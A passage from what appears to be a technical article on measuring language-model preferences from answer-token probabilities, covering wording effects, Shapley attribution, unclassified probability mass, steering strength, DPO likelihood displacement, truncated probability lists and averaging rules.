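Because every pair appeared in both orders, position cannot account for the other patterns. The larger number won between 70% and 79% of comparisons. Names with more "bouba" sounds, the soft ones that people associate with round shapes, won between 53% and 62%, and the effect was statistically significant in three of the five models. It is harder to say whether this is a preference, because a baby name is itself the option, and a researcher cannot reword it without changing the option. Swapping positions cannot show whether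 a model that favours soft-sounding names has a stable tendency to choose them or whether those strings are simply easier for it to produce.

The wording of the question also mattered. In all 21 cases that Blumer and colleagues plotted, a feature's success varied more across the 50 wordings than chance would explain. One obvious reason is that when asked which name it "would put first", the model overwhelmingly chose the alphabetically first one. For many other wordings, the researchers found no obvious reason. Imperative requests tended to strengthen the preference for the first option.

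### An audit of wording

Mohammadi studied the wording term in the most detail. His standard question asks the model to answer with a single letter, choosing between Flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and Flight B, which costs $350 and takes two. He built sixteen versions by giving each flight either price and either travel time, and did the same for hotels and smartphones. He tested four models with public weights: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Google's Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen 3.8 27B. He read the answer probabilities directly from the models instead of counting replies, so they have no sampling error.

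He began with changes that leave every word in place. Inserting four invisible zero-width spaces after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, an increase of 0.37 in log-odds. A fifth space lowered it to 0.500. Five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 0.915 to 0.593, a decrease of 2.00 in log-odds.

Mohammadi picked these two cases as illustrations, and they don't show the typical size of the effect. But for three of the four models, at least one of the additions he tested (1, 5, 20 or 100 line breaks) changed the log-odds on all sixteen flight questions. Such changes can also be hard to see in probabilities. The probability Gemma 4 31B gave the cheaper flight never exceeded 0.001, however many line breaks he added, yet its log-odds varied over a range of 5.19.

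He then combined ten edits that keep the question's meaning, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon, and compared their effect with that of a real change, a $150 increase in the price of Flight A. The figure for the ten edits is the sum of the credits he reports for them, which by construction equals their joint effect. The results for Muse Glimmer follow.

| Change to the question | Change in the log-odds of "A" |
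|---|---|
| Price of Flight A raised by $150 | −3.25 |
| Ten wording and layout edits | 0.50 |
| Both | −2.00 |

If the effects were additive, the last row would be −2.75. The price increase moved the log-odds by 3.25 in the original wording but only 2.50 after the edits, so the wording changed how strongly the model responded to the price.

Mohammadi divides a joint effect of this kind using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among the contributors that produced it. Each contributor's share is the average change it makes when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the contributors. If the ten edits count as one contributor, there are two orders. The price increase contributes −3.25 when it comes first and −2.50 when it comes second, an average of −2.88. The edits contribute 0.50 when they come first and 1.25 when they come second, an average of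 0.88. The averages add up to −2.00, the total in the table. Mohammadi treated each edit separately, so he needed all 2,048 combinations.

In both Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the total absolute credit for the ten edits exceeded the credit for the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. In both Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the ten edits combined on three quarters of the questions. Because the edits' credit is summed over ten edits, it can exceed the credit for the price change even when each edit matters much less.

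### A framing effect over 1,024 wordings

Writing "costs only $200" instead of "costs $200", which should make a price look small, had little average effect on Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight. Mohammadi added "only" to each of the 1,024 versions of the question that his ten edits can produce. It raised the probability in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248, with an average effect of −0.01 in log-odds. In the original wording, it raised the probability from 0.438 to 0.531, by coincidence the same change that four invisible characters produced.

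Some of the unchanged cases may have had small effects that disappeared when the software rounded the scores. The effects that Mohammadi reports for single edits in Muse Glimmer are all close to multiples of 0.125, which suggests such rounding. Rounding would not explain why "only" lowered the probability more often than it raised it.

Testing only the original wording would have suggested that the model responds to price framing as a customer might, but the same test with "is priced at" instead of "costs" would have found no effect. The result also doesn't generalize to other questions. "Only" lowered Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight on seven of the eight flight questions with unequal prices, all except the example above. In both Gemma models, "only" lowered the probability on that example in nearly every wording.

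### Reading the Shapley values

Mohammadi also divided the credit for the answer to a single question among the question's words. He replaced each of the flight question's 49 pieces with a blank and restored them one at a time, in 1,000 random orders. Counting the size of each piece's effect but not whether it favoured "A" or "B", the two prices and two travel times together received an estimated 11.2% of the credit for Muse Glimmer's answer. The 95% interval, which reflects the sampling of orders, runs from 9.8% to 12.4%. The "B" at the end of the instruction to answer "A or B" received the most credit of any piece. Over the sixteen flight questions, the median share for prices and travel times ranged from 8.6% in Muse Glimmer to 37.7% in Gemma 4 31B. The median share stayed below half in every model and for every product.

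The 89% figure depends on how finely the researcher divides the text, so it doesn't mean that 89% of the model's choice had nothing to do with the flights. Four of the 49 pieces would receive 8.2% if all pieces counted equally. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share for the four values was 19.1% with every word separate, 40.8% with the words grouped into ten phrases, and 64.7% with the four values separate and everything else in one group. Replacing the blanks with random tokens, or measuring probabilities instead of log-odds, mattered less and kept the median between 16.4% and 24.6%.

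The average also includes many prompts that nobody would write, such as a line of blanks containing only "$200". The price means little there, and its small effect lowers its credit. Removing any one price or travel time from the complete question moved Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, several times the credit that the same value received.

An average near zero can also result from effects in opposite directions. Putting both flights on one line raised the log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it was the last of the ten. Its average effect (Shapley value) was −0.08, which looks like no effect. Mohammadi therefore reports the average together with the effect of each edit alone and the effect of removing it.

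Credit can also understate a sentence's effect. Telling Gemma 4 12B "You are a consumer" lowered its probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, but the sentence received about 1% of the credit because it worked mainly by changing how the model responded to other words.

The share of credit for prices and travel times therefore measures how much the answer depends on those words compared with an all-blank prompt. It does not estimate the content term, C, or show why the model responds as it does or whether real customers would choose the same way. A label swap addresses the content term more directly, and Mohammadi's design already includes some, since some of the sixteen questions offer the same two flights with the letters exchanged.

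Ten of his flight questions have a clear answer, since one flight is better in price or time and no worse in the other. All four models chose the better flight every time, with log-odds of at least 2.38 in its favour. The better flight was Flight A in five questions and Flight B in the other five, so a preference for one label can't explain the result. The cases in which blank lines or the word "only" changed the balance came from a question where one flight was cheaper and the other faster.

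## What happens when probability leaves the classified tokens

A change in wording, a steering vector, or further training can also move probability from the classified tokens to unclassified ones. The preference log-odds may then stay the same or change a great deal, depending on how much probability each set loses.

### When the ratio stays the same

Suppose that after some change the first set keeps a fraction f of its probability and the second set keeps a fraction g. The new log-odds are

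ln(fa / gb) = ln(a / b) + ln(f / g).

The last term is zero only if f = g, so the log-odds and the preference share stay the same if and only if both sets lose the same proportion of their probability. If each set in the running example instead lost the same amount, 0.10, they would hold 0.20 and 0.10, and the share would rise from 0.60 to 0.67.

The table compares two ways in which the running example could lose probability.

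| Quantity | Baseline | Equal proportional loss | Selective loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue" set, a | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "Stop" set, b | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Unclassified | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Preference share | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Preference log-odds | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| Plain difference | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

If the "continue" and "stop" sets each lose 90% of their probability, the "continue" share stays at 0.60, but the plain difference between the sets falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The loss can also be selective. For example, the model may often begin "I'd rather stop" where it used to begin "Stop", which moves 0.15 from the "stop" set to the token "I". The "stop" set then keeps a quarter of its probability, so the log-odds of continuing rise by ln 4, or 1.39. The readout now shows a strong preference for continuing, although the model is as inclined to stop as before.

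The classified mass falls by 90% in the first case and only 30% in the second, so a researcher cannot tell from the size of the fall whether the ratio is still sound.

When only the unclassified logits rise, the softmax denominator grows and all the classified probabilities shrink by the same factor. Adding 2.94 to every unclassified logit would turn the baseline into the equal-loss case. But a new prompt or a steering vector changes the internal state from which the model computes all its logits, so there is no general reason to expect the classified logits to stay the same.

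### Where the probability goes

Probability can leave the classified tokens when the model refuses to choose, hedges with "It depends", or opens with a longer sentence. The format of its replies can also drift. In a long task, for instance, a model may start every reply with a line break or a bold marker. The output can also become incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) reports that over some ranges of steering strength, the most probable next token may be a dash or a full stop.

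Format drift is the most likely of these to affect both sets equally, because a line break can precede either answer. Longer openings are riskier, because a model trained to be polite might answer "Continue" in one word but use a full sentence to ask to stop. Refusals can also affect the sets unequally if a model that objects to one option declines the whole question instead of choosing the other.

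Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens, measures how far the whole distribution moved. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured it for 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The proportion of positions at which the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Total variation is therefore easy to interpret when averaged over many positions, but it cannot identify a distorted ratio. If no unclassified token loses probability, total variation is 0.45 in the equal-loss case and 0.15 in the selective case, even though the share is misleading in the selective case.

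### Bounds on the share

Suppose the researcher could follow every unclassified opening to the end of the reply and assign the reply to one side. If all these replies favoured stopping, the share for continuing would be a. If they all favoured continuing, it would be 1 − b. So

a ≤ resolved share ≤ 1 − b,

and the distance between the two bounds is the unclassified mass, 1 − m. At baseline, the share could lie anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80. After the equal loss, it could lie anywhere from 0.03 to 0.98, although the preference share is still exactly 0.60. After the selective loss, the range is 0.30 to 0.95. The bounds also hold if some replies choose neither option and the researcher calculates the share among the rest.

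Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) used the same reasoning in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* to bound the effect of surface form competition in multiple-choice tests. Nobody can list every synonym of an answer, but the unlisted synonyms together cannot have more probability than the unclassified mass. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In general, the leading option stays ahead whenever the unclassified mass is smaller than the gap between the top two.

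The plain difference is useful here because it is the gap the unclassified mass would have to overcome. With two options, the condition is met only if the leading set has a probability above 0.5. The running example fails it because the gap is 0.10 and the unclassified mass is 0.50.

These are worst cases, and a researcher often knows enough to narrow them. Let w be the fraction of unclassified replies that favour continuing, assuming all of them eventually choose. The resolved share is then

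a + (1 − m)w.

If w lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the resolved share at baseline lies between 0.50 and 0.70. After the equal loss, the same range for w gives a resolved share between 0.41 and 0.79. If w equals the preference share, the resolved share does too. Anyone who presents a conditional 0.60 as the model's general preference therefore assumes that w is also 0.60, whether or not they say so.

The assumption is fair for a line break or an opening quotation mark if the model gives the two answers in the same proportion afterwards. The researcher can test this by adding that token to the prompt and reading the probabilities again. After an opening such as "I", the choice may come several words later, so it is simpler to sample complete replies. If 40 of 100 unclassified replies favour continuing, the estimated share at baseline is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.025.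 This is half the standard error of w alone, because the classified tokens already hold half of the probability. After the equal loss, they hold only a twentieth, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the sampled replies.

An estimate of w made before an intervention may not hold afterwards. If unclassified replies that favour continuing have a total probability of 0.30 at baseline, and those that favour stopping have 0.20, w is 0.60. The selective loss adds 0.15 to the unclassified replies that favour stopping, which lowers w to 0.46. The resolved share is then 0.60, the correct value, if calculated with the new w, but 0.69 if calculated with the old one.

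No value of w suits a refusal. Its probability belongs in a category of its own, beside the shares for continuing and stopping.

### Does more classified mass help?

Another way to narrow the bounds is to rewrite the prompt until the model puts nearly all its probability on the listed answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with six language models on three multiple-choice datasets by adding the answer options and worked examples to the prompt. For models trained to follow instructions, two examples were enough to ensure that unlisted synonyms could have changed at most 5% of the answers on any dataset.

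Accuracy did not always rise with the classified mass, as it should have if surface form competition had been the main source of mistakes. In OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, two models trained only to predict the next token, the prompts that greatly increased the mass on the answers could substantially lower accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this can happen because listing the options shows a model which strings are allowed without showing which one is right.

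They also found that subtracting a baseline, as Holtzman and colleagues proposed, improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, which generally meant a low classified mass. But it generally reduced accuracy for the models that benefited from seeing the options. They point out that the correction creates a competition of its own, because it gives a lower score to answers that suit many different questions.

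Although these models are several generations old and a preference question has no accuracy to check, staying within the options is still separate from choosing well among them. A classified mass of 0.99 narrows the bounds to a width of 0.01 but does not correct a bias toward answering "A". A prompt that raises the mass from 0.50 to 0.99 also changes the measurement itself, so any change in the share could come from the added instructions.

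### Separating preference from utility

Xu and colleagues study the loss of classified mass as a result in itself. Steering a model towards a concept often makes its text worse, and they wanted to measure the shift towards the concept separately from the drop in quality. In one of their examples, a model writes a short restaurant review. Preference is its tendency to write a positive review rather than a negative one, and utility is its ability to write a readable review of either kind.

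For a question q, they take one answer that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite, and assume that

P(concept answer | q) = U × π and P(opposite answer | q) = U × (1 − π).

If U is the probability of a valid answer and π is the preference for the concept, the two answer probabilities are Uπ and U(1 − π). U cancels in their ratio, and the log of that ratio is the preference log-odds, ln(π / (1 − π)). Their sum is U, which gives the utility log-odds, ln(U / (1 − U)).

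In the running example, U is the classified mass. The utility log-odds fall from 0 at baseline to −2.94 after the equal loss, while the preference log-odds stay at 0.41. On this reading, the model has the same preference as before but has lost most of its ability to answer.

Xu and colleagues measured both quantities in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions about psychopathy and power-seeking and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. They compared three interventions: adding a vector to the activations, updating the weights of one part of the network, and updating them through LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. All three can be written as a change to one layer's output, scaled by a strength k, where k = 0 gives the unmodified model.

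The curves looked much alike across the interventions. The preference log-odds changed roughly linearly at small strengths, then went through a transition and flattened out. Utility was usually highest near k = 0, declined as the strength grew in either direction, and eventually levelled off.

To explain this, Xu and colleagues suppose that training leaves a model's activations concentrated in a limited region, and that the later layers can only interpret activations near it. A small push along the steering direction changes the preference. A large one takes the activations out of the region, and the later layers process them less reliably. They describe this decline with a function D(k) that lies between 0 and 1:

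preference log-odds = (αk + β) D(k) + c

utility log-odds = γ D(k) + d

As long as D(k) stays close to 1, preference changes linearly with k. In the second formula, k appears only through D(k), because the steering direction is assumed to have almost no direct effect on utility. The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings. This close fit is weaker support for the explanation than it seems, because the preference formula has up to nine adjustable constants and the curves are smooth.

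### If preference and utility are not independent

Any two positive probabilities whose sum is below 1 can be written as U × π and U × (1 − π), so the factorisation is always arithmetically possible. Interpreting it requires the assumption that U measures the ability to answer and that this ability is the same for both answers.

Suppose instead that a reply in favour of continuing begins with a classified token with probability v₁, and a reply in favour of stopping does so with probability v₂. Then a = v₁π and b = v₂(1 − π), which gives

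ln(a / b) = ln(π / (1 − π)) + ln(v₁ / v₂).

The selective loss fits this description. With π = 0.60 and both v₁ and v₂ at 0.50, the formula gives the baseline values of 0.30 and 0.20. If v₂ falls to 0.125 because the model now phrases its requests to stop as sentences, b falls from 0.20 to 0.05. Under the factorisation, preference would appear to have risen to 1.79 and utility to have declined. Both conclusions would be wrong, since π has not changed and the model still answers every time.

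A change in preference can also look like a loss of competence. The classified mass now equals v₁π + v₂(1 − π), so it changes whenever the preference does. If v₁ is 0.2 and v₂ is 0.6, steering that raises π from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the mass from 0.40 to 0.24, even if the model answers as competently as before. This effect could produce part of a measured trade-off between preference and utility. It can't fully explain the curves in Xu and colleagues' experiments, because it would have raised the mass when they steered in the other direction, and strong steering lowered the mass in both directions.

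Two measurements, a and b, cannot determine the three unknowns π, v₁ and v₂, so finding out whether v₁ and v₂ differ requires examining the unclassified replies.

In an open-ended task such as writing a restaurant review, the two written answers in a pair are only two of countless acceptable ones. Their combined probability can fall because the model has become incoherent or because it has started to write good reviews in another style. This sum approximates U much better when the answer is one word.

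### Log-odds under strong steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give a reason to measure steering in log-odds. They use Bayes' theorem to model whether a language model adopts a persona. The log-odds are the sum of the model's prior leaning towards the persona, which steering shifts, and the evidence from examples in the prompt. The same steering vector should therefore add about the same amount to the log-odds however many examples there are.

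They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by asking whether it would make various statements and reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general bias toward "Yes" would tend to cancel out. At steering strengths left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98.

This supports log-odds as the scale on which moderate steering has a simple effect, but a large change in log-odds does not necessarily mean the model is giving the target answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified language model in which every logit, and therefore the log-odds between any two tokens, changes linearly with steering strength. Most token probabilities in this model rise, peak and then fall, as a few tokens whose logits rise fastest take up most of the probability.

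The same rule applies in this invented example. For each unit of strength, a vector that favours continuing raises the logit of "continue" by 2, "stop" by 1, and the unclassified word "onward" by 3. The other logits do not change.

| Steering strength | "continue" | "stop" | "onward" | Log-odds, "continue" over "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
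| 5 | 0.17 | 0.0008 | 0.83 | 5.41 |
| 10 | 0.001 | below 0.0000001 | above 0.99 | 10.41 |

The log-odds rise steadily, even while the probability of "continue" falls almost to zero. In this case the concept has grown stronger, and a larger set of classified tokens would have captured the increase. But the log-odds would be identical if the unclassified token were a dash.

In a real transformer, the line eventually flattens because a normalisation step before the output keeps the logits from growing without limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the steering strength increases, the logits approach values that depend on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. At that point, the ratio of "continue" to "stop" would be the same for a pleasant task and an abusive conversation, so it would reflect the vector rather than the model's preference. The flat part of the preference curves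 in Xu and colleagues' work may show the logits approaching this limit, though Xu and colleagues attribute it to the activations leaving their usual region.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven language models and found the predicted rise and fall for most of the tokens they plotted. Steering in either direction also increased the models' prediction error on ordinary text. Near zero strength, the increase is proportional to the square of the strength, so mild steering adds little error. This favours comparing models at small strengths, where the total probability of the classified tokens is likely to have changed less.

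Even a large, coherent shift in log-odds may have little to do with how the model usually chooses. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. They measured success by the log-probability margin between the target answer and an alternative. As a reference, they copied the activations from a prompt with correct examples into every layer from the steering point onward, which raised the margin by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama.

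The steering vectors achieved 54% and 82% of these gains, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that correct examples typically produced at that layer. When Shih and colleagues scaled the vectors down to that size, the gains dropped to 0.7% and 1.7%. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same size as the steering vector moved the margin at least as much. Two came from the same task and were differences between the activations on prompts with correct examples and those with shuffled examples. The third was a steering vector for another task.

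Part of the effect also followed the literal answer word. Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models adapted to the new labels, but the effect of the vector did not reverse with them. If steering makes "continue" gain on "stop", the vector could therefore be pushing the model towards the word "continue" itself. The study covered one task and one layer per model, picked because steering worked well there, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

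An average shift can hide opposite effects on individual prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-option questions about behaviour and personality. Steering vectors that work on average can have no effect on some questions and the reverse of the intended effect on others. If steering raises the log-odds by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers them by 1 on the rest, the mean shift is 0.5, even though half of the prompts moved in the wrong direction.

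### Likelihood displacement in preference training

Training can widen the margin between two answers while making both of them less likely. The best-known case is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss depends on the difference between their log-probabilities, so training can reduce the loss even as both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

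Razin and colleagues found that training a model to prefer one answer can make that answer less likely, even in a very simple setting. Three small models answered questions about whether they agreed with a statement, and each training run used one prompt and two one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes", and they call this outcome catastrophic because "Yes" means the opposite of the answer they had rewarded. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lower-case "yes" gained, an outcome they call benign.

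A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of that token's vector with the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the internal state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, including their negative meaning.

Take invented vectors of (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −0.5) for "Yes". The difference between the first two is (0, −1). A step of size 1 in that direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. If the three words start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, a step of size 4 changes them to about 0.53, 0.0006 and 0.46. The log-odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 2.8 to 6.8, and the model is now nearly as likely to say "Yes" as "No". (Training also changes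 the token vectors themselves, which this example ignores.)

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives a general condition for whole responses. Let s₊ and s₋ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise each one fastest. If training weights the two responses equally, as DPO does, the equations in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* reduce to

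rate of change of the preferred log-probability ∝ ‖s₊‖² − s₊·s₋

rate of change of the rejected log-probability ∝ s₊·s₋ − ‖s₋‖².

The preferred response loses probability whenever s₊·s₋ is greater than ‖s₊‖². With ‖s₊‖² = 1, ‖s₋‖² = 4 and s₊·s₋ = 1.5, the preferred log-probability falls at a rate of 0.5 and the rejected one at 2.5, so the margin grows at a rate of 2. The margin cannot shrink under these equations because its rate of change is the squared length of s₊ − s₋.

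The consequences can be serious outside toy examples. When Razin and colleagues used this kind of training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful replies. Removing the training pairs whose two responses were most similar, by a measure based on the model's internal states, prevented much of the damage and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response.

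Later work treats the problem as general. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probability of both responses towards zero, and looks for training objectives that avoid it. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several earlier studies found that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Only a few responses to such questions are correct, so probability that leaves one of them is likely to go to an incorrect response.

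Not every report of displacement meets the original definition. *ACPO* (2026) tracks DPO in models that handle both images and text, using a reward that compares each response's probability with its probability under a reference model, normally the model before training. The preferred response's reward rose at first and then fell to about +2, while the rejected response's reward fell to about −25. The paper describes this as likelihood displacement, but under the usual definition of that reward, a positive value means the response is still more probable than under the reference model. Nearly all of the final margin of 27 came from suppressing the rejected response.

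The risk is greatest when comparing a model before and after training. If the two classified answers are "No" and "Never", the log-odds between them can rise while the model shifts toward answering "Yes", which is in neither set. A wider margin may also fail to carry over to free text. When Xu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B-IT with a DPO-based method, it chose the target answer on the psychopathy questions 91% to 99% of the time, up from 50%. On the power-seeking task, where the model writes its own replies, the same method scored between 1.87 and 1.93 out of 4, compared with 1.87 without steering.

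## How truncation, averaging and scaling change the result

So far, the running example has assumed a single prompt and access to every classified token's probability. In practice, an interface may hide some of the probabilities, and the researcher has to combine the rest over several words, phrases or prompts. The missing probabilities and the method of combining the rest can each change the preference share, even when the model's probabilities stay the same.

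### What a truncated list leaves out

Suppose "continue" has a probability of 0.30, "I" 0.25 and "Well" 0.15. Four words for stopping have 0.05 each, and the remaining 0.10 is spread across many unlikely tokens. The "continue" set has a total of 0.30 and the "stop" set 0.20, so "continue" has 0.60 of their combined probability.

An interface that returns the three most probable tokens shows only "continue", "I" and "Well". If the researcher assigns the missing words zero probability, the share for "continue" is 1.00 and the log-odds are infinite. But the three listed tokens account for only 0.70 of the probability, so the "stop" words could total anything from 0 to 0.30. Since "continue" has a probability of 0.30, its true share could be anywhere from 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.50 to 1.00.

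In general, let A and B be the probabilities of the listed tokens in the two sets, and R the total probability of all unlisted tokens. Then

A / (A + B + R) ≤ share ≤ (A + R) / (A + B + R).

The lower bound assumes that all of R belongs to the second set, and the upper bound assumes that it all belongs to the first. If the list already contains every token in the first set, the upper bound falls to A / (A + B). The bounds for unclassified replies had a similar form, but they reflected uncertainty about how a reply would continue. The model has already computed the values missing from this list, and a longer list would include them.

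An unlisted token also cannot be more probable than the least probable listed one. The table uses this limit and assumes that "continue" is the only word in its set.

| Tokens returned | "Stop" words visible | Share if missing words count as zero | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.86 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.67 |
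| 7 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With four tokens returned, the smallest listed probability is 0.05. No unlisted token can exceed that, so the three missing "stop" words have at most 0.15 between them, although the unlisted tokens total 0.25.

Counting missing words as zero overstates the preference for continuing in every row but the last. The probability of continuing is all on one word, while the probability of stopping is spread over four, and a short list leaves out the less likely ones. Averaging over more prompts would not remove this error, because each time it understates the probability of the option with more surface forms.

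### Filling in a missing token

When an answer letter was missing from the returned list, Santurkar and colleagues gave it either the total unlisted probability or the smallest listed probability, whichever was lower. The letter's true probability can't exceed either number, so the rule gives an upper bound, as they point out. Using an upper bound as an estimate favours the missing answer, but the error is small with a long list. The least probable of 100 tokens can have a probability of at most 0.01, compared with 0.10 for a list of ten.

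The rule works for one missing letter but can fail for a list of words. In the top-3 example, it gives each of the four "stop" words 0.15, the smaller of 0.30 and 0.15. Together they get 0.60, twice the probability that was left, so all the probabilities add up to 1.30. The share for continuing is then 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33, which reverses the preference and falls outside the possible range of 0.50 to 1.00. To avoid this, the researcher has to cap the total for the whole set. If n words of one set are missing and the smallest listed probability is p, their combined probability is at most the smaller of R and n × p, which is 0.30 here.

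Missing tokens cause more trouble for log-odds than for shares. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.99 and "B" is missing from a list whose smallest entry is 0.0005. The share of "A" is then between 0.9995 and 1, which is precise enough for most purposes. The log-odds are at least 7.6 but have no upper limit, so their mean over many prompts depends on the value the researcher substitutes for each missing probability.

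In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked a model to judge partly shown solutions to arithmetic problems by answering "A" or "B", and requested the five most probable tokens. They decided in advance to treat a reading as invalid if either label was missing, rather than fill in a value. In the main run of this experiment, both labels appeared every time and typically had more than 0.999 of the probability between them, so the rule excluded no readings. In a preference study, the same rule could remove the most one-sided choices, because a label is most likely to drop off the list when the model strongly favours the other one.

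### A shift that comes from the cut-off

Truncation can also produce a difference between two conditions when no classified token's probability has changed. In the top-3 example, suppose a new system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) lowers the probability that the model begins with "Well" from 0.15 to 0.04, and the lost 0.11 goes to many unlikely tokens. One of the "stop" words, still at 0.05, then enters the list in third place.

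The true share for continuing was 0.60 in both conditions, but counting missing words as zero makes it appear to fall from 1.00 to 0.86, as if the new prompt had made the model more willing to stop. The bounds on the share run from 0.50 to 1.00 in the original condition and from 0.60 to 0.86 in the new one. Because these ranges overlap, the lists do not show that the share changed.

The same false shift can appear when a steering vector raises an unclassified word, or when a researcher compares two models that split words into tokens differently. Comparing only tokens listed in both conditions would remove the false shift, but it would also remove real shifts in which a token became too unlikely to be listed.

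Interfaces differ in how many tokens they return, and the 2023 limits mentioned earlier may no longer apply. Documentation is not always reliable. Before comparing four providers, Zhu and Zhang tested how each handled the settings they needed and found four cases in which the service did not behave as documented. One model produced 39 times as many tokens as a supposedly hard limit allowed. A test request shows what an interface returns for a particular model at the time of the experiment.

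### Averaging over prompts

Most studies use many prompts, and there are several ways to combine the results. Suppose the "continue" and "stop" sets have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 on one prompt, and 0.01 and 0.04 on another. The "continue" set's share of the two sets' total probability is 0.90 on the first prompt and 0.20 on the second.

| Rule | Calculation | Share for continuing |
|---|---|---|
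| Mean share | (0.90 + 0.20) / 2 | 0.55 |
| Pooled share | (0.45 + 0.01) / (0.50 + 0.05) | 0.84 |
| Mean log-odds, converted to a share | (2.20 − 1.39) / 2 = 0.41 | 0.60 |

The mean share is the probability that the model would continue if someone picked one of the two prompts at random and forced a choice. The pooled share is the percentage of replies that would favour continuing, here 84%, if the researcher sampled equally many replies to both prompts and kept only those that began with a classified token. This gives the prompt with more classified mass ten times the weight of the other.

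This makes the pooled share sensitive to changes unrelated to preference. Suppose a stricter answer instruction raises the probabilities on the less decisive prompt from 0.01 and 0.04 to 0.10 and 0.40. That prompt's share is still 0.20 and the other prompt has not changed, but the pooled share falls from 0.84 to 0.55.

Mean log-odds suit the additive model behind the label swap, but a few extreme readings can dominate the mean. If the log-odds are 12 on one prompt and −0.5 on nine others, they average 0.75, which corresponds to a share of 0.68 for continuing. Yet the model favours stopping on nine of the ten prompts, and the mean share is 0.44. To limit such effects, Zhu and Zhang treated any share below 0.0001 as 0.0001 and any above 0.9999 as 0.9999, which keeps the log-odds between −9.2 and 9.2. The extreme value would not affect the median, which is −0.5 in this example.

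If the prompts fall into groups of different sizes, the researcher also has to choose whether to weight each prompt or each group equally. With 80 prompts about routine work and a share of 0.70, and 20 about hostile conversations and a share of 0.20, the mean over prompts is 0.60 and the mean over groups is 0.45. Experts have disagreed about this choice even for MMLU, a widely used knowledge test whose questions cover 57 subjects. Biderman and colleagues call it correct to average over questions and report that the choice changes results by several percentage points. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) recommend averaging over subjects to represent the range of fields better, and say that the choice usually makes little difference. For preferences, the right weighting depends on which situations the result should represent.

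### Summing a word list or averaging it

A researcher also has to combine the probabilities of the words in each set. Adding them gives the chance that the reply begins with any of those words. Some researchers may average the log-probabilities instead, because the software already reports them, but the average measures how likely a typical word in the set is.

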